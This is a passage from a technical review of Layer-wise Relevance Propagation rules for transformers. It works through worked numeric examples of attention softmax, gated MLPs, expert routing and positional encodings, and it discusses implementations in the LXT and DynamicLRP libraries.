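*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that a constant of this kind passes through a head unchanged, because the weights sum to one. The scores therefore cannot change the contribution of 3, yet AttnLRP assigns half of it to the weights, and that half ends up in the softmax bias. The frozen-attention rule assigns all of it to the values, which is better for this part of the output.

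The loss is largest when the softmax saturates, meaning that almost all the weight falls on one position. The slopes of the softmax are then close to zero. Keeping the values at 2 and −2 and the second score at 0, and raising only the first score, gives:

| First score | First weight | Output | Sent to the weights | Reaches the scores | Softmax bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.099 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.412 | 0.088 |
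| 3 | 0.953 | 1.810 | 0.905 | 0.271 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the head puts nearly all its attention weight on one position. Making the scores equal would reduce the output from 2 to 0, yet the query and keys receive almost no relevance. A query can therefore receive little relevance either because the scores hardly affected the output or because they affected it so strongly that small changes to them no longer matter. Telling these cases apart requires checking the attention weights as well.

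Achtibat and colleagues describe this failure for a standalone softmax, and consider it harmless in attention because relevance still flows through the values, as it does with frozen attention. However, a saturated head passes all its relevance to the values under the frozen-attention rule but only half under AttnLRP, so AttnLRP gives the head less weight relative to the residual stream. For the softmax at the model's output, they suggest a higher temperature, which divides the scores by a constant and flattens the distribution. They did not study this and instead start LRP from the logits.

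This is in some tension with their treatment of normalisation. They reject expanding LayerNorm at the actual input as meaningless because the remainder would absorb almost all the relevance, but they accept the same result in a saturated softmax. What happens at zero input formally distinguishes the two cases, but the information about why the head attended where it did is still missing.

You et al. raise two objections to the softmax rule. The first is that a gradient at the actual scores can't capture the large change that follows when an input is removed. They describe this for scores that are large and similar, and the last row of the table shows the opposite extreme. The second is that when all scores are equal, the softmax output is a default, but LRP spreads relevance over the inputs as if that output were evidence. This doesn't match the rule as they write it, which multiplies by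 the score, so scores of zero receive zero relevance and equal scores of any size receive relevances that sum to zero. Still, in their experiments on BERT, an older language model, frozen attention agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing single words.

For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps only the positive terms of the expansion, which reduces noise but takes more computation. When speed matters, they recommend bypassing the softmax, as frozen attention does, and keeping the other AttnLRP rules. Later applications often take the rules as given. For example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's transformer rules and states that total relevance is preserved across layers, but this holds for the softmax only if the bias is included.

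### Adding a constant to the scores

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so attention depends only on the differences between scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem. Ideally, the relevance assigned to a single score would also stay the same under this shift, but in AttnLRP it changes.

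Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 6.099 and 5. This doesn't change the weights, the output, or the relevances of the weights and values. But the first score's relevance rises from 0.412 to 2.287, and the second's falls from 0 to −1.875. Their sum is still 0.412. The second position now appears to have strongly opposed the output through its score, although the head's behaviour hasn't changed.

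The formula multiplies each score by a propagation coefficient, R(p_i) − p_i Σ_j R(p_j), which equals 0.375 for the first score and −0.375 for the second. Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change these coefficients, which always sum to zero. It therefore changes the individual relevances by 0.375c and −0.375c but leaves their sum unchanged. That sum is 0.375 times the difference between the scores, and dividing it between the two positions requires choosing a zero point for the scores.

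One remedy is to fix the zero point by centring the scores. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts the mean of each row of scores and studies the resulting matrix. In the example, the scores become 0.549 and −0.549, and each receives a relevance of 0.206. The attention-weighted mean is an equally reasonable centre, since Ali and colleagues' proposition uses it, and it gives relevances of 0.103 and 0.309. With either centre, adding a constant to every score leaves the relevances unchanged. The two centres still give different results, so centring replaces an arbitrary offset with a fixed convention and does not reveal a true share for each position.

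Such constants occur in real models. Some architectures, for example, add a learned bias to every key. The dot product of a query with this bias shifts all of that query's scores equally, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* shows that the key bias has no effect on the head's output. A query bias can affect the output, because its dot product varies from key to key.

A key bias has different effects on queries, keys and tokens. Let the query be 1 again, and let a key bias of 5 turn the keys from 1.099 and 0 into 6.099 and 5:

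- The query gets half the sum of the score relevances, which is 0.206 with or without the bias.
- The keys get 1.143 and −0.938 instead of 0.206 and 0.
- If the key bias keeps its own share of the relevance, as in the epsilon-rule, the first token receives 0.206 of its key's 1.143 and the second token receives nothing. These are the same amounts as without the bias. The shares left with the bias are 0.938 and −0.938, which cancel.

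Relevance for queries and input tokens is therefore safe in this case, but relevance for individual keys is not. Ranking key activations by relevance could pick out a position only because the model has a large key bias with no function. Token relevance is safe only if the code lets the bias absorb its own share. Code that divides this share equally among the inputs would pass the 0.938 and −0.938 on to the tokens. The same happens when the constant comes from a component that all the token vectors share, because then there is no bias parameter to absorb it.

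It is safer to report the query's relevance (the sum over all keys for one query) and the propagation coefficients, which measure how much a small change in each score would matter. Comparing one key with another requires a stated zero point.

### Earlier rules and why they failed

Researchers had propagated relevance through attention for several years before these rules. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied LRP to a recurrent Chinese–English translation model with attention. Its case studies show why attention weights alone were not enough. In one, the model left the word for "house" untranslated in a sentence about votes in the senate and house. Where the translation ended too early, attention was correctly focused on the missing word, but relevance was concentrated on the end-of-sentence marker and on "senate", which the model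 had already written. The paper gives only selected examples and does not test whether the relevances predict the model's behaviour.

Ding and colleagues divide a product's relevance between its factors in proportion to the factors. If the attention weight is 0.75 and the value is 2, a relevance of 1.5 splits into 0.409 for the weight and 1.091 for the value. This conserves relevance, but the split depends on the scale of the values. Doubling them and halving the next layer's weights would change the split without changing the model's output. The rule also fails when the factors nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum, which is only 0.01 for 0.75 and −0.74.

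Achtibat and colleagues describe Ding and colleagues' method differently. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, it applies the plain epsilon-rule to matrix products and so violates conservation. Ding and colleagues' formula for element-wise products conserves relevance, so the criticism is correct only if they used their separate rule for matrix products on the attention sum and applied it to both factors.

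Gradient × input produces the same doubling for a product of two inputs. Treating the attention weights as fixed assigns relevance of 1.5 and −0.5 to the values, and treating the values as fixed assigns the same amounts to the weights, so the total is 2 instead of 1. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, prove this for any matrix product. If relevance then passes unchanged through the softmax and doubles again at the product of queries and keys, one head returns three times the relevance it received, with the full amount going to each of the values, queries and keys. Voita and colleagues call the operations around the softmax linear and use a rule that keeps only positive terms. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the proof of doubling also applies to this rule.

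To correct the total, Chefer and colleagues compute both sets of relevances, then scale each set by the absolute size of its sum relative to the other's. Together, the two sets then match the incoming relevance. In a matrix product the two sums are always equal, so the scaling halves every relevance value. Apart from the stabiliser, this gives the same result as AttnLRP's rule for products, but Chefer and colleagues reached it four years earlier and without the Taylor or Shapley argument. Achtibat and colleagues criticise the scaling because it doesn't follow from their Taylor framework, though the values agree for attention products.

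The rescaling does more harm at residual additions, where Chefer and colleagues also use it. They introduce it there to limit the huge relevances that arise when large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel. It keeps both shares between zero and the total, but it also removes the sign. In the earlier example of a stream of 3 and a block output of −1, the shares change from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and 0.5, so the block gets positive credit even though it lowered the result.

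The softmax caused the most serious numerical trouble. Chefer and colleagues pass relevance through it with the identity rule, returning each weight's relevance to its own score, and Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding and colleagues do the same because they ignore non-linear functions. Voita and colleagues treat it as they treat LayerNorm, sharing the expansion's constant term equally among the scores. In the example, with relevances of 0.75 and −0.25 arriving at the weights, the options compare as follows:

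| Treatment of the softmax | Relevance of the scores ln 3 and 0 | After adding 5 to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder kept in a bias (AttnLRP) | 0.412, 0 | 2.287, −1.875 |
| Remainder shared equally | 0.456, 0.044 | 2.331, −1.831 |
| Remainder dropped, terms rescaled | 0.500, 0 | 2.776, −2.276 |
| Identity rule | 0.750, −0.250 | 0.750, −0.250 |

All but the first conserve relevance without a bias. But equal sharing and the identity rule assign relevance to the second score even when that score is zero. The epsilon-rule in the next step down can then produce very large messages, as it can at a normalisation layer. For example, if the score is zero because the elementwise products of the query and key are 1 and −1, a stabiliser of 10⁻⁶ turns the identity rule's −0.25 into messages of −250,000 and 250,000. AttnLRP avoids this because it always assigns zero relevance to a score of zero.

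Only the identity rule's scores in the table are unaffected by the added constant. This is of limited use, because the constant still changes the ratio of relevance to score, from 0.68 to 0.12 for the first position, and that ratio determines what reaches the query and keys. Dropping the remainder causes a different problem, a sign flip that isn't visible in the totals. The second weight fell below 0.5 because the first score was high, so the expansion's contribution to that weight is negative although the weight is positive. Dividing by the negative contribution changes the message from the second weight to the first score from 0.206 to −0.25. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such sign flips.

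The AttnLRP paper compared four treatments on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a passage about Mount Everest and a question about the height reached by the 1922 expedition. The token being explained was the "3" after "8,". Relevances stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP or frozen attention. With equal sharing or the identity rule, they ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

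Both unstable versions used AttnLRP's rules everywhere except at the softmax. The comparison shows that these softmax treatments are unstable when combined with the epsilon-rule, but it doesn't directly test the methods published by Voita, Chefer and their colleagues. Voita and colleagues, for instance, divide by positive terms only, which avoids this kind of cancellation. Of the two stable rules, AttnLRP placed the most relevance on the correct number in the passage, while frozen attention placed much of it on the start-of-text marker and on words such as "attracts". A heatmap that highlights the answer is easier to read, but the model may depend on the start-of-text marker, and one passage isn't enough to tell which rule describes the model better.

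## How are gated activations, expert routing and positional encodings handled?

AttnLRP applies the half rule to the product of attention weights and values. A gated MLP similarly multiplies the outputs of two branches, one of which first goes through an activation function. The backward pass therefore needs one rule for the activation function and another for the product.

### The identity rule for smooth activations

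Gated MLPs often use the activation function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1. GELU replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution, which also rises from 0 to 1. Treating the factor multiplying x as a constant makes either function linear, so all of the output's relevance goes to the input. This is called the identity rule, and *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) implements it this way for both functions.

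Gradient × input also differentiates the factor. For SiLU, it multiplies the incoming relevance by

x · SiLU′(x) / SiLU(x) = 1 + x · (1 − σ(x))

For positive inputs this number is at most 1.28, so the error is modest. For negative inputs it falls quickly, from 0.27 at x = −1 to zero near −1.28, where SiLU has its minimum, and to −0.76 at −2. Below the minimum, gradient × input assigns the input relevance with the opposite sign to the output. That is correct as a local sensitivity, because raising x there makes the output more negative, but it is misleading as a share of the output.

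As in normalisation layers, the identity rule is numerically stable here, because both functions output zero when their input is zero.

### One gated unit

Suppose the gate's input is 2 and the other branch is 3. SiLU(2) is 1.762, so the unit outputs 5.285, which is also the relevance to distribute.

| Method | Gate input | Other branch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6.545 | 5.285 | 11.829 |
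| Identity rule and half rule | 2.642 | 2.642 | 5.285 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 5.285 | 5.285 |
| Identity rule, other branch frozen | 5.285 | 0 | 5.285 |

Gradient × input gives a total relevance of 2.24 times the output. The product doubles the relevance, and the slope of SiLU on the gate's side adds another 24% of the output.

The other three methods conserve relevance but differ in how they treat the gate. The half rule splits relevance equally between the two branches, since setting either to zero would make the whole output zero. Freezing the gate treats it as a constant scaling factor, so all the relevance goes to the other branch and none passes through the gate to the inputs that opened it.

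Shapley values show when freezing the gate is reasonable. With a baseline of zero for both factors, they give the half rule. If the gate's baseline is instead a typical activation of 1.5, its share falls to 0.392 and the other branch gets 4.892. If the baseline equals the gate's current value, 1.762, the gate gets nothing, as it does under freezing. Freezing therefore suits a gate that hardly varies between inputs, while the half rule suits one that is usually near zero.

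The choice of rule matters less for input features that feed both branches. If a single feature determined both the 2 and the 3, it would receive 5.285 under all three conserving rules. The rules assign different relevance to features that mainly affect one branch and to the gate's own neurons, which receive none when the gate is frozen.

### Conflicting evidence from LSTMs and Mamba

The half rule comes from work on LSTMs, recurrent networks that update a memory cell at every word. Sigmoid gates, with values between 0 and 1, scale what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) credits the half rule to the work behind *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement-learning method for delayed rewards.

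Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, argue that when a gate multiplies a signal, the signal should receive all the relevance and the gate none, because gates are meant to control the flow of information but are not information themselves. They support this with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, and the gate's term in the expansion vanishes.

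That argument doesn't apply to SiLU, which can be zero. In the unit above, the nearest point with zero output has a gate input of 0 and leaves the other branch at 3. The same expansion would therefore give all the relevance to the gate.

Arras and colleagues tested rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies, using an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five sentiment classes. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with the most relevant words if the model had classified the sentence correctly and the least relevant if it hadn't. The rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal was among the best methods. The rule that splits relevance equally between gate and signal did hardly better than deleting words at random.

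Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found the reverse for the output gate of Mamba, a sequence model that also carries a state from one token to the next. Mamba computes

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the input, h_t the state and y_t the output. The matrices A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, so they control what the state keeps, takes in and releases. A SiLU gate then multiplies the output.

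MambaLRP freezes the three matrices and the normalisation denominators. It uses the identity rule for SiLU and the half rule for the output gate. In code, the half rule replaces the product with half of it plus a frozen copy of the other half, which halves the gradient without changing the forward value.

The study compared variants by removing inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the predicted class's logit, so a higher score is better. The language model has 130 million parameters, and the image model, Vim-S, is a vision version of Mamba.

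| Variant | Film reviews (SST-2) | Images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| All MambaLRP rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary gradient for the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Ordinary gradient for A, B and C | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The identity rule improved the scores by only about 2%. How the output gate was treated mattered more. Freezing it did worse than leaving its relevance doubled, although of the two only freezing conserves the total relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the half rule because it scales both branches' derivatives equally and so keeps the gradient's direction, whereas freezing removes one of the derivatives. Because the other branch carries the information from earlier tokens, they did not test freezing it.

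The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A, B and C do much the same job as an LSTM's gates, and MambaLRP freezes them, as Arras and colleagues recommend. The half rule did well only for the gate outside the recurrence. The ablation compares freezing A, B and C with the ordinary gradient, not with the half rule, so it supports the recommendation only indirectly.

The half rule probably failed in LSTMs partly because a forget gate multiplies the memory cell at every word. The rule therefore halves the relevance on that path at every step, leaving less than 0.1% after ten words.

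The other is instability. Suppose a gate's input is 0.01, computed as 1 − 0.99, and the signal is 2. A sigmoid gate then has the value 0.5025, so the output is 1.005 and the gate's half of the relevance is 0.5025. Without a stabiliser, the epsilon-rule in the layer below splits this half into messages of about 50 and −50. A SiLU gate with the same input has the value 0.005, so its half is also 0.005 and the messages are about 0.5 and −0.5.

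Like Mamba's output gate, gated MLPs use SiLU or a similar function, and the product occurs once per block, with the residual stream bypassing it. Achtibat and colleagues also got better results with the half rule than with a frozen gate in Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the half rule is the better default for current language models.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer has several MLPs, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. In Mixtral 8x7B, a linear router scores eight experts and keeps the two with the highest scores. A softmax turns those two scores into weights, and the layer adds up the two experts' outputs with these weights:

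Σ_i Softmax(TopK(W_g x))_i · FFN_i(x)

Here W_g is the router's weight matrix and FFN_i is expert i. Achtibat and colleagues give no separate rule for this formula, but their existing rules determine the backward pass. The layer works like an attention head with experts in place of values. Half the relevance of each weighted output goes to the expert and half to its weight. The weights' half passes through the softmax to the selected scores, then through W_g to the token's vector.

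If a router scores three experts at ln 3 (about 1.099), 0 and −0.01 and keeps the first two, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If their outputs in one feature are 4 and 2, the layer outputs 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Each product's relevance is split equally between the expert and its weight, so the experts receive 1.5 and 0.25, and the weights receive the same. The softmax rule passes 0.206 of the weights' combined 1.75 to the first score and nothing to the second. The remaining 1.544, or 44% of the layer's relevance, stays in the softmax bias.

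The loss is large because the two outputs have a common part of 2, which the scores cannot change. As in attention, the softmax bias absorbs half of that part. When only one expert is selected, the softmax of its score is always 1, so the bias absorbs the entire half of the relevance assigned to the weight.

Freezing the routing weights would assign relevance of 3 and 0.5 to the experts and none to the router. AttnLRP's rules did better than freezing in an ablation on Mixtral. The improvement could come from assigning relevance to the router or from halving the experts' relevance compared with the residual stream, and the ablation doesn't separate the two.

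Neither approach explains the choice of experts. The third expert scored 0.01 below the second, so it was not selected and received no relevance. Suppose its output would have been −6. Raising its score by 0.02 would put it in the second expert's place and lower the layer's output from 3.5 to about 1.48. The output jumps where the two scores cross, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. Measuring the effect of the choice requires another forward pass with a different expert selected.

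### What PA-LRP adds for positional encodings

Attention does not depend on word order, apart from the mask that hides later tokens, so transformers need a separate signal for position. Some models add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. Llama and many other current models use rotary encodings instead. These rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

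*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods drop the relevance of positional encodings. Its method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its positions and otherwise follows AttnLRP.

For both learned encodings and fixed sine and cosine encodings, the epsilon-rule splits the relevance of the sum between the embedding and the position vector, as at a residual addition. If the embedding is 3 and the position vector is −1, a relevance of 2 divides into 3 and −1, and a heatmap that counts only the embedding's share omits the −1. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers with learned encodings, position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. Code that reads relevance from the sum of the two vectors includes the position share but doesn't show it separately.

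For rotary encodings, AttnLRP treats the rotation as a constant and passes all the relevance through it. PA-LRP treats the rotation matrix as a second factor and applies the half rule, so position i in layer k receives

R(rotation_{i,k}) = ½ R(rotated query_i) + ½ R(rotated key_i)

In the attention head from the previous section, the query and the first key each had a relevance of 0.206, so the rotation at each of those positions gets half of that, 0.103. With frozen attention, no relevance would reach the queries and keys, so the rotary positions would get none.

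This formula sets each positional score to half the relevance of that position's query and key, regardless of whether the rotation mattered. At position zero, the rotation leaves the query and key unchanged but still receives half of their relevance. A map of these scores therefore shows where queries and keys matter, but cannot separate position from content.

The final heatmap adds the positive parts of the token's relevance and of the positional relevance from every layer, and discards the negative parts. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance, but this last step does not conserve it. In the example with learned encodings, relevances of 3 and −1 become 3 instead of their sum, 2.

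They also construct a case in which position alone determines the output and existing rules give every token zero. It uses ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts attention scores according to distance, and a head whose values all equal one constant. But the calculation omits the softmax and multiplies the values by the raw scores. With the softmax, the head outputs the constant regardless of position, so the example doesn't show that such a case occurs in real attention.

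### Results for PA-LRP

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on Llama models. They tested the fine-tuned models on film reviews, and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions and next-word prediction. One test restores tokens in order of relevance and measures the area under the curve of the output's squared error, where lower is better. "Position only" uses only the positional relevance.

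| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Llama 2 7B quantised, film reviews | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP had a lower error than AttnLRP in every row. The paper's text gives an improvement of 51% for TinyLlama, but that figure is for the position-only variant, and the full method improved by 39%. In the pruning test, which removes tokens instead, the gain on film reviews was smaller for Llama 2, where the error fell from 6.548 to 6.325. For TinyLlama, the error rose slightly, from 4.030 to 4.082.

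The image results were mixed. PA-LRP preserved the DeiT models' accuracy better than AttnLRP when the least relevant parts of an image were masked first, by 3.97 points on average for the predicted class. When the most relevant parts were masked first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Its heatmaps matched the outlines of objects somewhat better, and overlap rose from 50.1% to 51.4% for the Base model and from 52.9% to 55.9% for Tiny.

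An ablation on Llama 2 suggests that much of the gain comes from how PA-LRP adds up relevance. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, the error in the restoring test rose from 6.521 to 7.124, still below AttnLRP's 7.629. In the pruning test it rose from 6.325 to 7.158, above AttnLRP's 6.548. The experiments don't include a version of AttnLRP that sums the positive relevance of queries and keys in every layer without calling it positional. Without that comparison, the results are stronger evidence for collecting relevance inside attention than for a distinct role for position.

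## What does it take to run these rules on a large model?

One way to run these rules is to use their formulas to compute the relevance each operation passes to its inputs, layer by layer. Another is to freeze or halve factors so that the ordinary gradient becomes the propagation coefficient, then compute gradient × input once. With a negligible stabiliser, both methods give the same relevances, but the second is faster and takes far less code.

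### Explicit messages and modified gradients

Let u = a − b and z = 3 · SiLU(u), with a = 3 and b = 1. Then u is 2, SiLU(u) is 1.762 and z is 5.285. The explicit method passes all 5.285 down to u, divides it by u, and multiplies the result separately by u's two terms, 3 and −1. The relevances are 7.927 for a and −2.642 for b.

For a whole layer, Achtibat and colleagues write this step in matrix form, dividing the relevance by the layer's outputs, multiplying by the transposed weights, and then multiplying by the layer's inputs. The layer below starts by dividing by those same inputs, so most of these multiplications and divisions cancel. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* does this for an MLP. The result is a product of transposed weight matrices, with the ratio SiLU(u)/u at the activation, and a single multiplication by the input at the end. In the example the ratio is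 0.881, so the coefficients are 3 × 0.881 = 2.642 for a and −2.642 for b. Multiplying them by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives the same relevances as before.

Deep-learning libraries already compute such matrix products when they compute gradients, so only the non-linear operations need changes. Ali and colleagues had used this shortcut for frozen attention, and Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP. The pseudocode below applies it to a block with RMSNorm, rotary encodings and a gated MLP:

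```
freeze(t)      : returns t, but blocks its gradient
half(t)        = 0.5*t + freeze(0.5*t)
norm(x, scale) = scale * x / freeze(sqrt(mean(x*x) + 1e-6))
silu(u)        = u * freeze(sigmoid(u))

block(x):
    n = norm(x, scale_1)
    q, k, v = rotate(n @ W_q), rotate(n @ W_k), n @ W_v
    x = x + half(attention(half(q), half(k), v)) @ W_o
    n = norm(x, scale_2)
    return x + half(silu(n @ W_gate) * (n @ W_up)) @ W_down

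e         = token embeddings of the prompt
logit     = model(e)[last position, chosen token]
c         = gradient of logit with respect to e
relevance = sum over features of e * c
```

To get the frozen-attention rule instead, replace the attention call with `attention(freeze(q), freeze(k), v)` and drop the `half` around it.

The two methods can give different results because the explicit method adds a stabiliser at every linear layer, while the gradient method doesn't need one, as it never divides by a linear layer's output. In the earlier unit z = 2a − b, when the output is 0.01, a stabiliser of 0.01 absorbs half of the relevance, but the modified gradient passes on all of it.

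With modified gradients, each bias keeps its own share of the relevance. An explicit implementation can also omit the bias or divide its share equally among the inputs. In the earlier example z = 2a − b + 1, the inputs get 6 and −2 with modified gradients, 7.5 and −2.5 if the bias is omitted, and 6.5 and −1.5 if its share is divided equally.

The gamma-rule changes the weights, so freezing and halving alone can't reproduce it. One solution is to compute a second output z′ with the modified weights and return z′ · freeze(z/z′). The result has the original value and the gamma-rule's coefficients, but computing it takes an extra matrix multiplication per layer.

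### The LXT library

LXT, the code library for AttnLRP, contains both methods. Its explicit version, which Achtibat and colleagues used for their 2024 experiments, replaces standard PyTorch functions with LXT functions that compute the same forward pass but return relevance instead of a gradient in the backward pass. A general wrapper can do this for any module by dividing the relevance by the output, calling the gradient routine, and multiplying by the input, but the result is the epsilon-rule only if the module is linear.

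The efficient version uses modified gradients. It replaces parts of the model classes in Hugging Face's Transformers library while the program runs (monkey patching). The developers now maintain only this version, and LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* recommends the explicit code only for learning and debugging.

The summary page for the LXT package, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental because relevance skews towards the first token. Mixtral, which Achtibat and colleagues tested, is not on the list. The developers state that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

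Most of GPT-2's logits are negative, so a heatmap that starts from one logit can have its signs reversed. One fix in the LXT tutorial is to start with a weight of 1 on the chosen logit and −1/N on each of the others, where N is the vocabulary size. This explains the difference between the chosen logit and roughly the average logit. The tutorial describes this as equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but the gradient of a softmax probability would weight the other logits by their probabilities, not equally. The tutorial's alternative for GPT-2 is CP-LRP, which Arras and colleagues recommend.

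LXT has no gamma-rule of its own. For vision transformers, the tutorial uses the rule from Zennit, an older LRP library, and runs 15 combinations of γ for the convolutional and linear layers. The user then compares the heatmaps by eye, which favours those that look plausible, whether or not they describe the model accurately.

Adding a new architecture means editing its normalisation, attention and MLP code by hand, and it is easy to make mistakes. For example, LXT's own sample code for RMSNorm subtracts the mean, which LayerNorm does but RMSNorm does not, so copying it into a Llama model would change the predictions.

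### DynamicLRP and its promises

Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove this manual work. Their method, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to named modules. PyTorch records these operations in a graph during the forward pass so it can compute gradients, and DynamicLRP sends relevance through the same graph.

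The difficulty is that PyTorch keeps only what gradients need. The derivative of a sum is 1 with respect to each operand, so PyTorch discards the operands, but DynamicLRP's rule for addition depends on them. The algorithm therefore postpones the calculation with what Lee and colleagues call a promise. Suppose an addition of 3 and −1 receives a relevance of 2:

1. The algorithm moves through the graph from the output towards the input. It normally processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every operation that used its result.
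2. At the addition, it creates a promise that stores the relevance of 2, and starts a branch towards each missing operand.
3. Each branch records the forward function and relevance rule of every operation it passes. It stops at the first one whose output it can recover from stored tensors. It might pass a reshaping step, for example, and stop at a matrix multiplication.
4. Replaying the recorded forward functions rebuilds the operands, 3 and −1, and the addition can now divide its relevance.
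5. The recorded relevance rules carry each share down to the operation where its branch stopped, and normal propagation resumes there.

If a branch reaches another addition, the algorithm creates a second promise under the first. It rebuilds the operands of that second addition, adds them, and returns the sum to the first promise.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock. Suppose the first addition takes its operands from B and D, where D depends on E and B depends on E through C. The branch to B finds its value and waits for the promise to complete. The branch to D has to continue to E, but E can't be processed until relevance arrives from C, which is waiting for B. DynamicLRP breaks the cycle by letting the D branch read E's value early without passing any relevance into E. The promise can then complete, and E passes on its relevance once it has received relevance from both paths.

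Lee and colleagues prove that no two branches pass through the same operation, so rebuilding operands takes at most about one extra forward pass. Extra memory grows with the number of promises. RoBERTa-large, a language model with 1,465 recorded operations, needs 243 promises. The algorithm reuses the stored paths on later runs.

The modified gradient avoids the problem because, under the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser, an addition passes its propagation coefficient to both operands unchanged, whatever their values. DynamicLRP needs the values because it propagates relevance rather than a coefficient, and its rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to the operands' absolute sizes. In the addition above, this rule assigns 1.5 to the 3 and 0.5 to the −1, which loses the sign just as Chefer and colleagues' rescaling does.

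### Coverage, accuracy and speed

Lee and colleagues report rules for 31,464 of 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. The exception is a weight-normalisation step in a speech model. The counts they list for the individual models add up to only 30,865, but the difference hardly changes the percentage of operations covered.

A method covers an operation if it has a rule for it, but that rule may not suit the operation's role in the model. MambaLRP, for instance, needs different rules for different multiplications in the same model. DynamicLRP covers every operation in Mamba, but Lee and colleagues report no accuracy results on Mamba.

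They do compare accuracy on other models. The first four rows below give the area between the two removal curves, as in the MambaLRP tests. The last two give the share of questions where the most relevant token was in the answer. Higher is better in every row.

| Model and task | AttnLRP or Zennit | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, images | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16, images | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 3.73 | 3.18 |
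| Llama 3.2 1B, next word | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| BERT, correct answer | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| BERT, model's own answer | 0.805 | 0.986 |

On Llama, DynamicLRP scored 15% and 18% lower than AttnLRP. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AttnLRP's sharper peaks, which they think rank-based tests favour, but these tests use only the order of the tokens, which sharpening a heatmap doesn't change. The cause may instead be the rule for addition or the gamma-rule with γ = 1, which Lee and colleagues used on text although Achtibat and colleagues reserve the gamma-rule for images. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

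The speed results are mixed too. On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP processed 9.74 images per second to AttnLRP's 6.02, but used 1.6 GB of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96 GB. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, DynamicLRP processed 21.79 images per second to Zennit's 29.41, and used 2.3 GB to Zennit's 1.4 GB. Plain gradient × input processed 59.89 images per second on the vision transformer. A modified gradient should run nearly as fast, so the AttnLRP figure probably reflects Zennit's explicit rules. Lee and colleagues describe DynamicLRP as efficient for models with a billion parameters, but they give timings only for these two image models.

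### Time and memory

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt. Switching off gradients for the model's weights, as LXT's tutorial does, makes the backward pass take about as much compute as a forward pass. The alternative to a backward pass is to remove or alter each token in turn and rerun the model, which takes one forward pass per token, or 512 for a 512-token prompt.

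Perturbation needs little memory, but a backward pass requires activations from every layer. Checkpointing reduces this memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass. With 64 layers, storing the inputs of 8 evenly spaced layers and recomputing 8 layers at a time takes memory for about 16 layers instead of 64. Achtibat and colleagues report that checkpointing takes two forward passes and one backward pass, with memory that grows with the square root of the number of layers. Hugging Face allows checkpointing only in training mode, which normally switches on dropout, the random deletion of activations. LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to zero so that the explained score doesn't change at random.

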